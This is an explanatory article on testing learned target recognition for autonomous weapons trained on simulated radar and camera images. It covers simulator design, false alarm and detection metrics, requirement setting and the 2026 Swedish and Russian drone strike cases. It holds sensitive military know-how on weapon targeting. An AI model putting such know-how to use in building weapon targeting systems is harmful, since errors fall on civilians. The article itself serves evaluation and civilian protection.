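# Validating learned target recognition for autonomous weapons trained on synthetic data

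## What learned target recognition is and why it is trained on simulated data

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that assigns an object in sensor data to a class, such as a type of vehicle. The task is nearly as old as radar. In the Second World War, operators listened to the returned signal and judged whether it came from a bomber or a fighter. Engineers later replaced this judgement with statistical rules that compared each new signal with a library of stored ones. Today a neural network often does this work. Developers show the network thousands of labelled images and adjust its weights until its outputs match the labels. The trained model is the recogniser that testers must test.

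Learning makes validation harder in one respect. Nobody wrote down the rule the network uses to tell a tank from a lorry, so testers cannot simply read and check it. Instead, they mostly show the network images and record its answers. The network also had no chance to learn anything the training images left out.

How much a recognition error matters depends on where the recogniser is used. In a reconnaissance aircraft, it may mark a target on a map for an officer to review. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so nobody reviews the recogniser's output before the attack.

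Press reports tend to conflate three separate steps between the sensor and the attack. Detection finds the parts of an image that contain objects, naming assigns each object to a class, and the decision to attack applies a rule about which named objects to strike and when. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an engineering post by a Swedish supplier of drone software, describes one such sequence. A small network detects and names objects in a single pass, outputting a box, a class and a confidence for each object in a camera frame. A scoring formula then ranks the objects by criteria that the user can set for each mission, and the top-ranked object goes to the steering system.

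A tester needs to separate the jobs because one can fail while another succeeds. A recogniser may correctly identify a tank whose crew has just surrendered, and no score for identifying tanks will show that the attack rule was bad. An error in one job can also cause an error in the next. Scaleout's drone has no range-finder, so it estimates distance from the object's apparent size and the known dimensions of its class. If the recogniser mistakes a lorry for a launcher that is 50% longer, the drone will overestimate the lorry's distance by 50%.

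### What the sensors record

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image by combining the echoes a moving antenna receives along its path. It works at night and, at suitable wavelengths, through cloud and vegetation. Metal structures produce the strongest echoes, so armed forces favour SAR for finding vehicles. An infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so a running engine or armour plate warmed by the afternoon sun changes the image. A visible-light camera records reflected light, so it needs the scene to be lit.

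In each case the recogniser receives a signature, the pattern an object produces in a given sensor from a given angle. Signatures are unstable, most of all in SAR, where a vehicle looks little like its photograph. It appears as a cluster of bright points where plates and corners reflect the radar pulse back towards the antenna. If the vehicle turns a few degrees, some of those points disappear and others appear.

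*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes besides angle that change a vehicle's SAR signature. Camus and colleagues work at the French engineering firm Scalian and for the French defence ministry. The signature varies with the radar's frequency, bandwidth and noise, and with the vehicle's moving parts, such as its turret and doors, and removable parts, such as fuel tanks. It also varies with the ground, because waves bounce between the vehicle and the soil before they return, and rough soil bounces them differently from smooth soil. When Camus and colleagues left this variation out of the training images, accuracy fell by more than 4 per cent, a modest loss from a source that a developer might never think of as part of the target.

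### Why measured data are scarce

Measured data are recordings made by a real sensor of real objects. A recogniser can cope with all the variation above only if its training set contains it. Suppose a developer wants one SAR image of a tank for each degree of the compass, from six heights, with twelve turret positions, with and without external fuel tanks, with doors open and shut, on five kinds of ground. That makes 360 × 6 × 12 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 518,400 images of one vehicle with one radar. The standard experiment on MSTAR, a public collection of measured SAR images, uses 6,874 images for all ten of its vehicle classes. A network can interpolate between neighbouring views, so it will not need every combination, but nobody knows in advance which ones can be left out.

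The set must also include confusers, which are objects that may be mistaken for targets, such as civilian trucks. Each image needs a correct label, so somebody has to know exactly what was in front of the sensor and in what state.

An army can collect radar images of its own tanks by driving them around a test range, limited only by its budget. It can rarely do the same with a likely opponent's vehicles, which the recogniser most needs to identify. A captured vehicle helps, but it is a single example with one set of equipment, and it may be damaged. Camus and colleagues accept that for many targets of interest there may be no measured images.

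The shortage is somewhat different for cameras, because a war produces a great deal of footage. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that this footage is often too sensitive to move, too bulky to transmit from the front and too slow to label by hand. The article draws on a statement by two companies that sell a remedy, Scaleout and the French firm AI Verse, so it may exaggerate these obstacles. Camus and colleagues, who call simulation the only viable way to cover the variation, also have an interest, since they build simulators. These interests do not change the arithmetic, however, and a programme of real flights seems unlikely to fill half a million cells for every vehicle of interest.

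Developers therefore turn to synthetic data, which are sensor images computed by a simulator from 3D models and physical approximations. They can combine these with measured data. One method trains the network first on a large synthetic set and then on a smaller measured one. Another uses a second network to retouch synthetic images until they resemble measured ones. Both methods need measured data, and Camus and colleagues report that in their earlier work a retouching network could not improve images of vehicle classes missing from its training data. These methods therefore help least with vehicles that nobody has been able to record, so the recogniser may have to learn those from simulation alone.

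### How a simulator makes an image

To simulate an image, the user first obtains or builds a 3D model of the vehicle, a mesh of small flat facets, and gives each facet a material with its own electrical properties. The user then places the model on a patch of simulated ground and sets the position from which the sensor views it. Camus and colleagues used ready-made models from the internet, one per vehicle class, with generic materials, and deliberately did not match them to the particular vehicles in the measured test images. Researchers in earlier studies had tuned their 3D models to the test vehicles, which would not be possible in operations.

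The next step is a physical approximation of how the waves behave. Solving the full equations of the electromagnetic field gives the most faithful result but takes far too long for mass production, so fast simulators simplify the problem. Salsa, the simulator Camus and colleagues use, treats the radar wave as a bundle of rays that bounce from facet to facet as light does off mirrors. It applies a more careful formula only at the last facet, to compute the strength and phase of the returning field. It saves more time by computing the scene once, from the middle of the antenna's path, although a real radar sends hundreds or thousands of pulses along that path. It therefore misses any effect that arises because the view changes slightly as the antenna moves.

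This calculation produces an ideal image, in which each reflecting point is a perfect dot on a background without noise. No real radar produces such an image, so a model of the sensor spreads each dot to the resolution of the real instrument, adds the faint side lobes that surround bright points, and adds thermal noise. By changing only the sensor model, a developer can use the same ideal image to simulate a sharper or noisier radar. Camus and colleagues vary the sensor model at random during training so that the network does not come to depend on one setting.

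Simulation makes far more images available. On a single consumer graphics card, Salsa produced 21,600 images of ten vehicles in under ten minutes. With thirty different ground surfaces for each image, it produced 648,000 in less than four hours. Every label was correct without extra work, because the user had chosen which vehicle model to put in the scene.

Camera simulators follow the same order but model different physics. AI Verse says its platform models heat signatures, surface reflectance, atmospheric scattering, lens distortion and motion blur, and argues that this closes the gap with real imagery. Defence Blog adds that nobody has independently verified the improvements in the field.

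Testers have a different reason to distrust each step. The mesh may lack a fuel tank that every vehicle in the field carries. The approximation may omit a reflection that matters, or the sensor model may assume less noise than the sensor on the aircraft produces. Images with these errors can still look convincing, and a network can fit them closely while learning the wrong thing.

### Domain shift, the synthetic-to-measured gap and validation

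Domain shift is any difference between the data a recogniser was trained on and the data it receives in use. Camus and colleagues describe two ways simulation causes it. A slow, faithful simulator produces realistic images, but too few to cover more than a small part of what the sensor will encounter. A fast, crude simulator produces plenty of images, but they are all slightly inaccurate and may not overlap with real ones at all. Salsa is meant as a compromise between the two. Domain shift can also occur when the training data is real, for example when a recogniser trained on summer recordings is used in snow.

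The synthetic-to-measured gap is the drop in performance when a recogniser trained on synthetic data is applied to measured data. It quantifies the effect of domain shift, and its size depends on the baseline. If a recogniser correctly identifies 98 per cent of new synthetic images and 80 per cent of measured ones, the gap is 18 points. If an otherwise identical recogniser trained on measured data would have scored 90 per cent on the measured images, the loss could as fairly be put at 10 points. The gap can be wide. Camus and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which a standard network trained directly on simulated SAR images reached an accuracy of only 65 per cent.

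Validation means showing with evidence that a system does what its intended use requires, not merely that it meets its written design. A contract might ask for 95 per cent accuracy on an agreed set of images. If that set contains no snow, a recogniser can pass and still be unfit for a winter campaign. The distinction matters early for a recogniser trained on synthetic data, because the test images that are easiest to obtain come from the same simulator as the training images and share its faults. A high score on them shows only that the network can recognise simulated targets.

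### Two cases from 2026

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The flight was part of a munitions programme of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, and Scaleout supplied the onboard software. People set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but did not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, adds that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. TechRadar notes that BAE's own release about the event does not mention the strike.

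Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* confirms part of this: during the BAE demonstration, the onboard model told several target types apart, and separate logic selected among them. It is unclear whether the company's longer engineering post describes the same demonstration. The post describes an "arctic strike demonstration" at Karlskoga, where BAE held its event, but lists the targets as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, with no engineering vehicle. Tom's Hardware treats it as a separate flight, which may be right.

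The post claims that the system was "tested and validated in Arctic climate". It reports that position estimates settled within one or two metres of the target, that each frame took about 30 milliseconds to process, and that pursuit stayed stable when the camera briefly lost the object. These figures are useful for assessing how the system locates and steers towards a target. The post also acknowledges that heavy fog challenged the detection models, but it does not report how often the recogniser missed vehicles or confused them. By the definition above, this is a demonstration and falls some way short of validation. Scaleout acknowledges that "a static detection model reflects the conditions it was trained on", but does not disclose what those conditions were. The announcement of its partnership with AI Verse concerns models for surveillance and for countering drones, and does not link synthetic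 images to the January recogniser.

In the other case, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had used an experimental system to select its target. According to the summary in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage believe that operators sent the drone towards that particular station and that software chose the aim point in the last stretch of the flight. They think the system had learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone did not reach the tanks because it failed to get round a building and exploded beside it.

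Semafor's headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) claims slightly more than the investigators do, since people had picked the station. Claims that the strike was the first of its kind also need care. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, made the narrow claim that it was the first documented case of a Russian autonomous system killing civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier.

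Investigators cite physical evidence that the drone selected its target visually: a small Nvidia computer of a kind common in robotics, the absence of antennas for remote control, and unencrypted files with images of the terrain and code that listed the categories of object to recognise and attack. Accounts differ on where the hardware came from. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the computer and readable code were found in the wreckage, apparently that of the drone in question, while The Insider reports that the computers came from other Russian drones. If The Insider is right, the conclusion about this flight rests partly on the drone's resemblance to those others.

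Even if the investigators are right, the deaths do not show that the recogniser mislabelled anything. It may have identified the tanks correctly while the steering failed. A correct label would not have made a petrol station in a city a lawful target either, and its lawfulness is a question for the people who chose the station and wrote the list. The list of categories also does not show what data the recogniser was trained on. Nothing published about the Swedish drone or the Russian one shows which images its recogniser learned from, whether any of them were synthetic, whether anyone tested it, or how often it was wrong in tests.

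## Deciding what the test must show

An error rate for the Swedish or the Russian drone would have been of little use unless the reader also knew which errors it counted, on which vehicles and in what weather, and how high a rate the buyer had agreed to accept. A requirement specifies these things before anyone looks at the data.

A requirement is testable if a practical set of measurements could show that the recogniser fails it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, gives the first aim of such a system as high detection rates with low false alarm rates. No recogniser could fail to meet that aim, because it contains no number. A requirement with a number can still be impractical to test. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* considers a limit of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre. To check it, testers would have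 to establish what was on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

The requirement has to be set before the test, because a tester who picks the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the recogniser look good. The chapter says the buyer should write the specification, since sellers naturally describe their products in the best possible terms, but that the people paying often say instead, "just try your ATR on the data and see what happens".

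### Operating conditions

Operating conditions are the stated range of targets, sensor settings and surroundings in which the recogniser must work. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes test problems that the US Air Force released in 2003 and sorts the conditions into these three groups. The table combines entries from the paper's list and the textbook's with a few from the previous section.

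| Group | Factors to state |
|---|---|
| Target | type and version; position of turret and hatches; fuel barrels or added armour; damage; camouflage netting |
| Sensor | waveband; resolution; noise; the angle at which it looks down; vibration; dirt or partial failure |
| Surroundings | ground and vegetation; weather; time of day; nearby objects, such as a line of trees |

Each factor then needs a range. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes each condition by a parameter, its allowed values and, where relevant, how often each value occurs. The frequencies matter because a recogniser that fails only in snow will look excellent if 2% of the test images contain snow and poor if half of them do. The true operating region is often smaller than the full set of combinations, because some conditions, such as deep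 snow and an air temperature of 35°C, don't occur together and don't need to be tested together.

*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) reviewed work on the MSTAR collection and found more than 17 versions of the collection's "standard" conditions and more than 33 of its "extended" ones. Because these conditions are loosely defined, many published results cannot be compared directly.

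Buyers may also exclude some cases from the score. Under the textbook's scoring rules, a missed target need not count if it was out of range, mostly hidden or under netting. This is reasonable for missed tanks, but the same exemption for half-hidden civilian vehicles would remove the hardest cases from the figure that matters most to civilians.

### Classes, confusers and protected vehicles

MSTAR's ten usual classes are eight types of combat vehicle, a bulldozer and a lorry. In the standard experiment, mistaking the bulldozer for a tank counts the same as mistaking one model of tank for another. Wise and colleagues used the same collection but treated the bulldozer and the lorry as confusers, so calling either a target was a false alarm. This brings the test much closer to what the buyer of a weapon needs to know.

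Some objects are hard to class as targets or non-targets. If a military lorry is a target, detecting the civilian version might count as correct or as a false alarm, and the textbook leaves each project to decide. One option is to put such objects in a "don't care" class that doesn't affect the score. That suits the metal reflectors engineers place to calibrate a radar, but it would be indefensible for civilian lorries in a weapon test, because the law obliges an attacker to distinguish them from military ones.

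Medical vehicles are harder still, since armies build some ambulances on the hulls of armoured carriers. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) points out that the operator of a long-range weapon may have no chance to see a red cross at the point of impact, so the weapon would have to detect it. But a painted cross will hardly show in a radar image, because it changes neither the shape nor the metal of the vehicle. Hinck and colleagues propose that protected sites transmit radar and radio signals that weapons would recognise. This would need international agreement.

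Until then, the buyer can list the ambulance as a separate class, and the tester can measure how often the recogniser mistakes it for a carrier. If the sensor cannot distinguish the two, the buyer should state this in the requirement and protect ambulances by other means, such as limits on where the weapon may search. Those limits can fail too. Hinck and colleagues cite protected facilities at Kunduz in 2015 and al-Atareb in 2021 that were attacked despite protected zones based on transmitted GPS positions.

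### The errors and who bears them

A confusion matrix is a table of test results with one row for each true class and one column for each possible answer. The numbers in the example below are invented, and it uses only three classes to keep the table small.

| True class | Called tank | Called launcher | Called civilian | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 178 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 200 |
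| Launcher | 10 | 180 | 3 | 7 | 200 |
| Civilian vehicle | 9 | 11 | 900 | 80 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of targets that the recogniser classifies as a target of any kind. Here it is 380 out of 400, or 95%. The other 5% are misses, which harm the attacker's own side because a missed launcher can keep firing.

The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the recogniser classifies as targets, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Any harm from these errors falls on the people in and around those vehicles. Engineers also use the term for false alarms per square kilometre, per hour or per image, so the requirement must specify the unit. The textbook mentions a video system that could raise 30 false alarms a second on a single rock, which could be counted as one or as many.

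Misidentification means mistaking one type of target for another, which happened to 22 of the 400, or 5.5%. It may only waste a weapon on a less important vehicle, but it is more serious if friendly forces use one of the confused types. Even correct identification may not protect them, because NATO members and their opponents both own T-72 tanks.

The classifier rejected 13 targets and 80 civilian vehicles, meaning that it assigned them no class. Rejecting a target has the same consequence as any other miss, while rejecting a civilian vehicle does no harm as long as the weapon then does not attack it.

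The matrix does not show calibration, which is how closely the recogniser's stated probabilities match the actual share of targets. If the recogniser is well calibrated, about 80% of the objects to which it gives an 80% chance of being a target are targets. Poor calibration harms people indirectly, when someone relies on the stated probabilities to decide how sure the weapon must be before it attacks. Wise and colleagues measure calibration by dividing the results into five equal groups and comparing the average stated probability in each group with the actual share of targets. They then average the calibration error with a measure of how well the scores separate targets from other objects. A requirement should treat the two measures separately, because good separation can hide poor calibration.

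All of these figures depend on the detector that finds objects for the recogniser to classify. If the detector passes on only the clearest targets, the recogniser has an easier task, and the targets the detector missed may never enter the matrix. The requirement therefore also has to fix the detector's setting.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong requirement

Overall accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose a test contains 100 images of each of ten classes of vehicle, eight military and two civilian. One recogniser confuses 50 of the 800 military vehicles with other military vehicles and makes no other errors. A second identifies every military vehicle correctly but calls 50 of the 200 civilian vehicles tanks. Both are 95% accurate, although the second mistakes a quarter of the civilian vehicles for targets.

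Accuracy remains a poor measure even when the test set contains realistic proportions of targets and civilian vehicles. With one target per 100 civilian vehicles, a recogniser that never declared a target would be 99% accurate. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar example of a useless model that would be 99.99999% accurate because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

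A buyer could instead give the worse errors more weight. *Two Quantitative Methods Measuring Comparing Performance Binary Classifiers* (Petty, 2025) examines scores of this kind and estimates weights for one of them from MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety. Weights at least make the judgement explicit. But in a weighted total, destroying more launchers can still offset attacking more lorries. Separate limits on misses and false alarms prevent this.

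An average over all civilian vehicles can also hide a dangerous weakness. If 4% of the civilian vehicles in a test are fuel tankers, and the recogniser mistakes a quarter of the tankers for launchers but makes no other errors with civilian vehicles, its false alarm rate is only 1%. The textbook's name for confusers that cause far more than their share of errors is "bad actors". A careful buyer would set a limit for each type of civilian vehicle, though this requires many more measurements.

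### How often a declaration is right

A commander may care less about the share of civilian vehicles the recogniser mistakes for targets than about how often its target declarations are right. That depends on the ratio of targets to civilian vehicles where it is used. The recogniser in the table declares 95% of targets and 2% of civilian vehicles to be targets. Suppose it is used where there is one target for every 100 civilian vehicles. Among 100 targets and 10,000 civilian vehicles, it would make 95 correct declarations and 200 false ones, so only about 32% of its declarations would be right. In the test, 380 of 400 declarations, or 95%, were right because the test set held two targets for every five civilian vehicles.

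In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *r* the number of civilian vehicles per target, the share of declarations that are correct is *d* / (*d* + *rf*). Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the share in this example to about 90%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 33% if the false alarm rate stayed at 2%. In ordinary traffic, then, how much a declaration can be trusted depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

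Test sets tend to hide this effect. Wise and colleagues define a mission called "Target-Poor", yet 30% of its images show targets. The recogniser's stated probabilities have the same weakness, since they depend on an assumed mix of objects. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) describes a hypothetical sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence over both Kiev and New York. An operator who knows where such bombers are likely to fly might correct the figure to 90% for Kiev and 0.01% for New York.

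### A requirement for the running example

The following sections use a hypothetical radar recogniser with ten vehicle classes, eight of them targets and two civilian, and the option to reject an input. Its main requirement is to classify civilian vehicles as targets at most 1% of the time within the stated operating conditions. The test must show this with 95% confidence, which means that if the true rate were above 1%, a test of this design would wrongly pass the recogniser no more than 5% of the time.

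A recogniser that rejected everything would meet this requirement, so the buyer must also set a minimum detection rate. The 1% figure is only illustrative and may not be acceptable. At that rate, with 95% detection and 100 civilian vehicles per target, slightly fewer than half of the declarations would be right. If errors on different vehicles were independent, a weapon that examined 70 civilian vehicles would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm, which might well surprise a buyer who had seen only the 1% figure. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

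### Who should set the threshold

Many recognisers give each object a score and declare a target when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more targets but also causes more false alarms. Testers can plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve is a different trade-off between missed targets and false alarms, and testers cannot tell from the curve alone which trade-off to prefer.

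The developer is a poor choice to make that judgement because it wants to win a contract. Testers can measure the curve, but they have no authority to decide how many wrongly attacked lorries are acceptable for each launcher destroyed. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, their narrower job is to check that the measures reflect how important each error is to military users. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) likewise has developers retrain and recheck the model until it reaches performance figures set in the requirements process.

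Neither arrangement guarantees a say to the people whom a false alarm would kill, although the guidebook allows for consulting "other communities". This is a reason for the defence ministry, with legal advice, to set the maximum false alarm rate and allow commanders only to lower it. If users can lower the threshold in the field, testers should test the lowest setting the software allows. Even then, according to the textbook, a fixed threshold does not guarantee the same performance on new data.

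### Whether human performance is a fair yardstick

The guidebook advises against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans". The phrase could refer to the average person or the best one, and to their typical performance or their worst. Human results also depend on the display, the time allowed and fatigue. People remember images from earlier rounds of a test, while a recogniser normally does not. They may also receive different data, since the software can often use finer gradations of brightness and more frames per second than a screen shows.

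Still, the comparison addresses whether civilians would be safer if people did the job, which a fixed limit does not. A trial with human analysts can therefore help the buyer choose the limit. Suppose that trained analysts, given the same radar images and the same few seconds for each, mistook 3% of civilian vehicles for targets. A limit of 1% would then require the system to do better than the analysts on that task, though in practice an analyst might also wait for a second image or ask a colleague. The buyer would write the 1% into the requirement, and testers could check it without repeating the human trial.

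## Checking the simulation against real measurements

A tester with measured images of all ten vehicles in the running example could test the recogniser on those and ignore the simulator. Usually, images of some vehicles are missing. The tester then has to check the simulator itself, to argue that it was good enough on the vehicles that were measured and that there is no reason to expect worse on the others.

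Engineers can check a simulation by comparing a synthetic image with a measured image of the same object, comparing a set of synthetic images with a set of measured ones, or training a recogniser on synthetic images and testing it on measured ones. The third method comes closest to what the tester wants to know, but it is the least helpful for finding what to fix.

### Comparing images of the same object

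In a paired comparison, an engineer starts with a measured image whose conditions were recorded when it was taken, simulates the same vehicle from the same angle with the same radar settings, and looks for differences. A bright point that appears only in the measured image may come from a bracket that is missing from the 3D model.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released about 1,300 pairs of measured and synthetic images in 2019 as the SAMPLE collection. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), a paper on training recognisers with these pairs, reports that the synthetic backgrounds differ noticeably from the measured ones in their grain and in how strongly the ground reflects, because the simulator treated the ground as one uniform rough surface.

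Comparing paired images cannot show whether such a difference would cause recognition errors, since a network might ignore the background or rely on it. The comparison can also give mixed results. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) set a measured image of a BMP-2, a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle, beside images from two simulators. Each simulator came closer to the measurement on some parts of the vehicle, so a buyer could not have determined which one to use by looking at the images.

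### Comparing whole sets of images

Sets of synthetic and measured images can be compared without pairing each synthetic image with a measured one. One method is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it does no better than chance on new images, it has not detected a difference between them.

Park, Williams and colleagues, in *Utility of modeling and simulation in data-starved scenarios*, tried this on lobster traps, which were plentiful in their measured data. Their sensor was a synthetic aperture sonar, which works like SAR but uses sound instead of radio waves. They began with a clean 3D model of the wire cage, then added background noise, an error in the assumed speed of sound, uncorrected movements of the sonar, and dents of up to 2 cm in the wires. The dents mattered a good deal, because an undamaged cage produced crisp patterns that were missing from real traps battered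 by use.

The classifiers trained on 650 measured and 231 simulated images, then had to tell 345 new measured images from 252 new simulated ones. Park and colleagues report that the classifiers made more mistakes as the simulation became more realistic. The classifiers also made more mistakes with a smaller network and coarser input, so a developer can pass this check by using a weak classifier.

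The researchers covered parts of the test images with random pixels to find out which parts helped the classifiers tell simulated images from real ones. Covering the background reduced the classifiers' accuracy, and covering the trap reduced it more. The trap was therefore the main giveaway, so the engineers knew to focus on it.

Even a perfect match between the simulated and measured sets can hide errors in individual classes. If a simulator swapped the signatures of the tank and the lorry, the sets would still match as a whole, but the recogniser would misidentify both vehicles. The tester can catch this error by comparing the sets class by class, provided there are enough measured images of each class.

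An engineer can also compute a distance between the synthetic and measured sets, without training a classifier. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) did this for small drones seen from the ground, by passing both sets through a general-purpose image network and measuring how far apart its outputs lay. Adding nearly 20,000 colour photographs of birds to the synthetic training set increased the distance, as expected. It also improved detection on measured thermal images for every type of network they tried, perhaps because birds are shaped rather like drones. They compared too few training sets to calculate a correlation, so this is only a single counter-example, but it is evidence against accepting a simulator on distance alone.

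The distance between synthetic and measured images means little unless the tester knows how far apart two measured datasets usually are. In the drone study, the measured datasets differed substantially from one another because each thermal camera converts heat into brightness differently.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of a network on synthetic SAMPLE radar images with heavy random noise added. They measured how far new images lay from the training images in the network's internal representation, and flagged the distant ones as outliers. In the four copies they examined closely, a tester who used this distance to predict accuracy would have wrongly expected the networks to do better on measured images than on synthetic images without added noise. The method flagged 48% to 92% of those synthetic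 images, but the networks classified 91% to 99% of them correctly. It flagged 16% to 32% of the measured images, on which accuracy was 69% to 87%.

Distance was somewhat informative, since all four networks were less accurate on the outliers in the measured set than on the other images. It may help identify individual images that deserve suspicion, but it does not provide an error rate.

### Training on synthetic images and scoring on measured ones

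Scoring on measured images gives a result in the same units as the requirement. Park and colleagues also scored this way, with networks trained to tell lobster traps from other objects on the seabed. Each training set had 400 images of traps, ranging from all simulated to all measured. They tested the networks on 345 measured images of traps, with other objects from a site left out of training. Training on measured traps alone always gave the best result, and the drop in performance from using simulated ones was generally larger in bigger networks.

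They then removed the simulated traps to see whether these had helped. Bigger networks generally did better without them. Smaller networks tended to benefit from the simulated traps only when they had few or no measured traps to learn from, such as four or none.

Park and colleagues expect a more faithful simulator to do better. The experiment's design may also have contributed to the result, because every object that was not a trap came from measured data. A network could therefore do well in training by labelling anything that looked simulated as a trap. The earlier experiment had shown that networks can tell simulated data from measured data, and a bigger network would presumably learn this shortcut more easily. A developer who mixes the two kinds of data should therefore simulate some of the non-targets as well.

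A low score on measured images doesn't necessarily mean that the simulator is poor, because the score also depends on the learning method. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) trained a standard network on images from MOCEM, a simulator that Scalian develops for the French defence ministry. The network classified 24% of the measured MSTAR images correctly. With a larger network and a training method designed for synthetic data, they reached 75% from the same simulated vehicles.

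### Changing only the simulator

To isolate the effect of the simulator, Camus and colleagues gave MOCEM and Salsa the same ten 3D models and materials in their 2025 study, and used the same method to train recognisers on the output of each. The two simulators share most of their physics, but they calculate echoes differently. MOCEM searches the 3D model for shapes that usually dominate a radar signature, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates the echo of each from a formula. Salsa traces rays through up to five bounces and adds up the returns.

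Accuracy on measured MSTAR images was 80.58% with MOCEM and 86.35% with Salsa. A gap of nearly six points is large for two such similar programs, and it suggests that a change that looks like a technical detail can matter to the buyer. It does not prove that Salsa is better in general, because Camus and colleagues switched off several of MOCEM's optional effects, some of which take too long for mass-producing images or need vehicle details they did not have.

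Training on both sets together raised accuracy to 87.91%. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors of the two simulators partly cancel, but the combined set also had more training images, which may explain the gain. Compared with training on Salsa alone, about 50 more of the 3,203 test images were classified correctly.

The recogniser trained on both sets got 99% of the bulldozer images right but only 76% of the T-72 tank images, mostly because it labelled a fifth of them as T-62s. That confusion is fairly harmless for a weapon meant to attack either tank. The errors on the lorry are more worrying, because about 16% of its images were mislabelled and eight of the nine other labels were combat vehicles. Unless nearly all of the mislabelled lorry images were labelled as bulldozers, this recogniser would far exceed the 1% limit in the running example, although an option to reject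 might have caught some of the errors.

Camus and colleagues add that they got similar results on a second set of measurements, with different vehicles and a different radar, which the team that made the training images had never seen. This is the most reassuring result in the paper, but they give no figures for it.

### Ground reflections and ray density

Comparing whole simulators does not show which simplification hurt performance. Camus and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of Salsa at a time. In one experiment, they varied the reflections between a vehicle and the ground beneath it. They produced one set of 21,600 images with flat ground and nine more sets with rough ground, ranging from a tarmac-like surface to extremely broken terrain. They also trained on images with no such reflections. For each ground, they trained three recognisers and averaged the scores.

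| Ground in the training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Flat ground | 79.4% |
| Nine rough surfaces | 82.3% to 86.4% |

Adding flat ground to the simulation helped surprisingly little. A smooth surface reflects like a mirror, producing echoes that are too regular and too sharply aimed, so the network probably learned patterns that a real field seldom produces. Among the rough surfaces, moderately rough bare soil did best and gently undulating ground did worst. Soil moisture made only a minor difference.

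As far as Camus and colleagues know, the MSTAR vehicles behind these scores all stood on the same field, so the measured images can show which simulated ground suits that field but not how well recognisers work on another. The researchers tested that with synthetic images. Recognisers trained on one surface averaged 93.0% on new images with the same kind of ground, and lost about 3.7 points when the ground was different. Those trained on all nine surfaces averaged 93.6% across every kind of ground, and did as well on measured images as those trained on the best single surface.

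The simulator predicted the 3.7 points, but nobody has confirmed them with measurements from a second field. The prediction is still a good reason for a tester to ask for such measurements.

The other experiment concerned the number of rays. Each ray in Salsa represents a small patch, so larger patches mean fewer rays and a faster simulation. The table gives the side length of each patch, treating it as a square.

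| Side of the patch per ray | Time for 21,600 images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | about 7 hours | close to 85% |
| 1 cm | about 7 minutes | 85% |
| 3 cm | about 1 minute | 81.5% |
| 10 cm | about 1 minute | 79.5% |
| 32 cm | about 1 minute | 41.55% |

Reducing the spacing between simulated rays from 1 cm to 1 mm took more computing but did not improve accuracy. Accuracy slipped at spacings above 1 cm and fell sharply at 32 cm, because rays that far apart miss much of the vehicle's shape. A tester therefore learns little from knowing only which simulator was used. The same program and 3D models produced a recogniser that was right 85% of the time at one ray spacing and usually wrong at another.

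### Why a realistic look is a poor criterion

Asking an experienced radar analyst whether the synthetic images look right can mislead a tester, as it would have in the ray experiment. With patches of 3 cm, the vehicle signatures differed only slightly from those at 1 mm, but accuracy was about 3.5 points below its best. At 10 cm the signatures had visibly deteriorated, but accuracy fell by only another two points. In the 2025 comparison, people would have found it hard to tell either simulator's unlabelled images from measurements, yet accuracy differed by almost six points between the two simulators.

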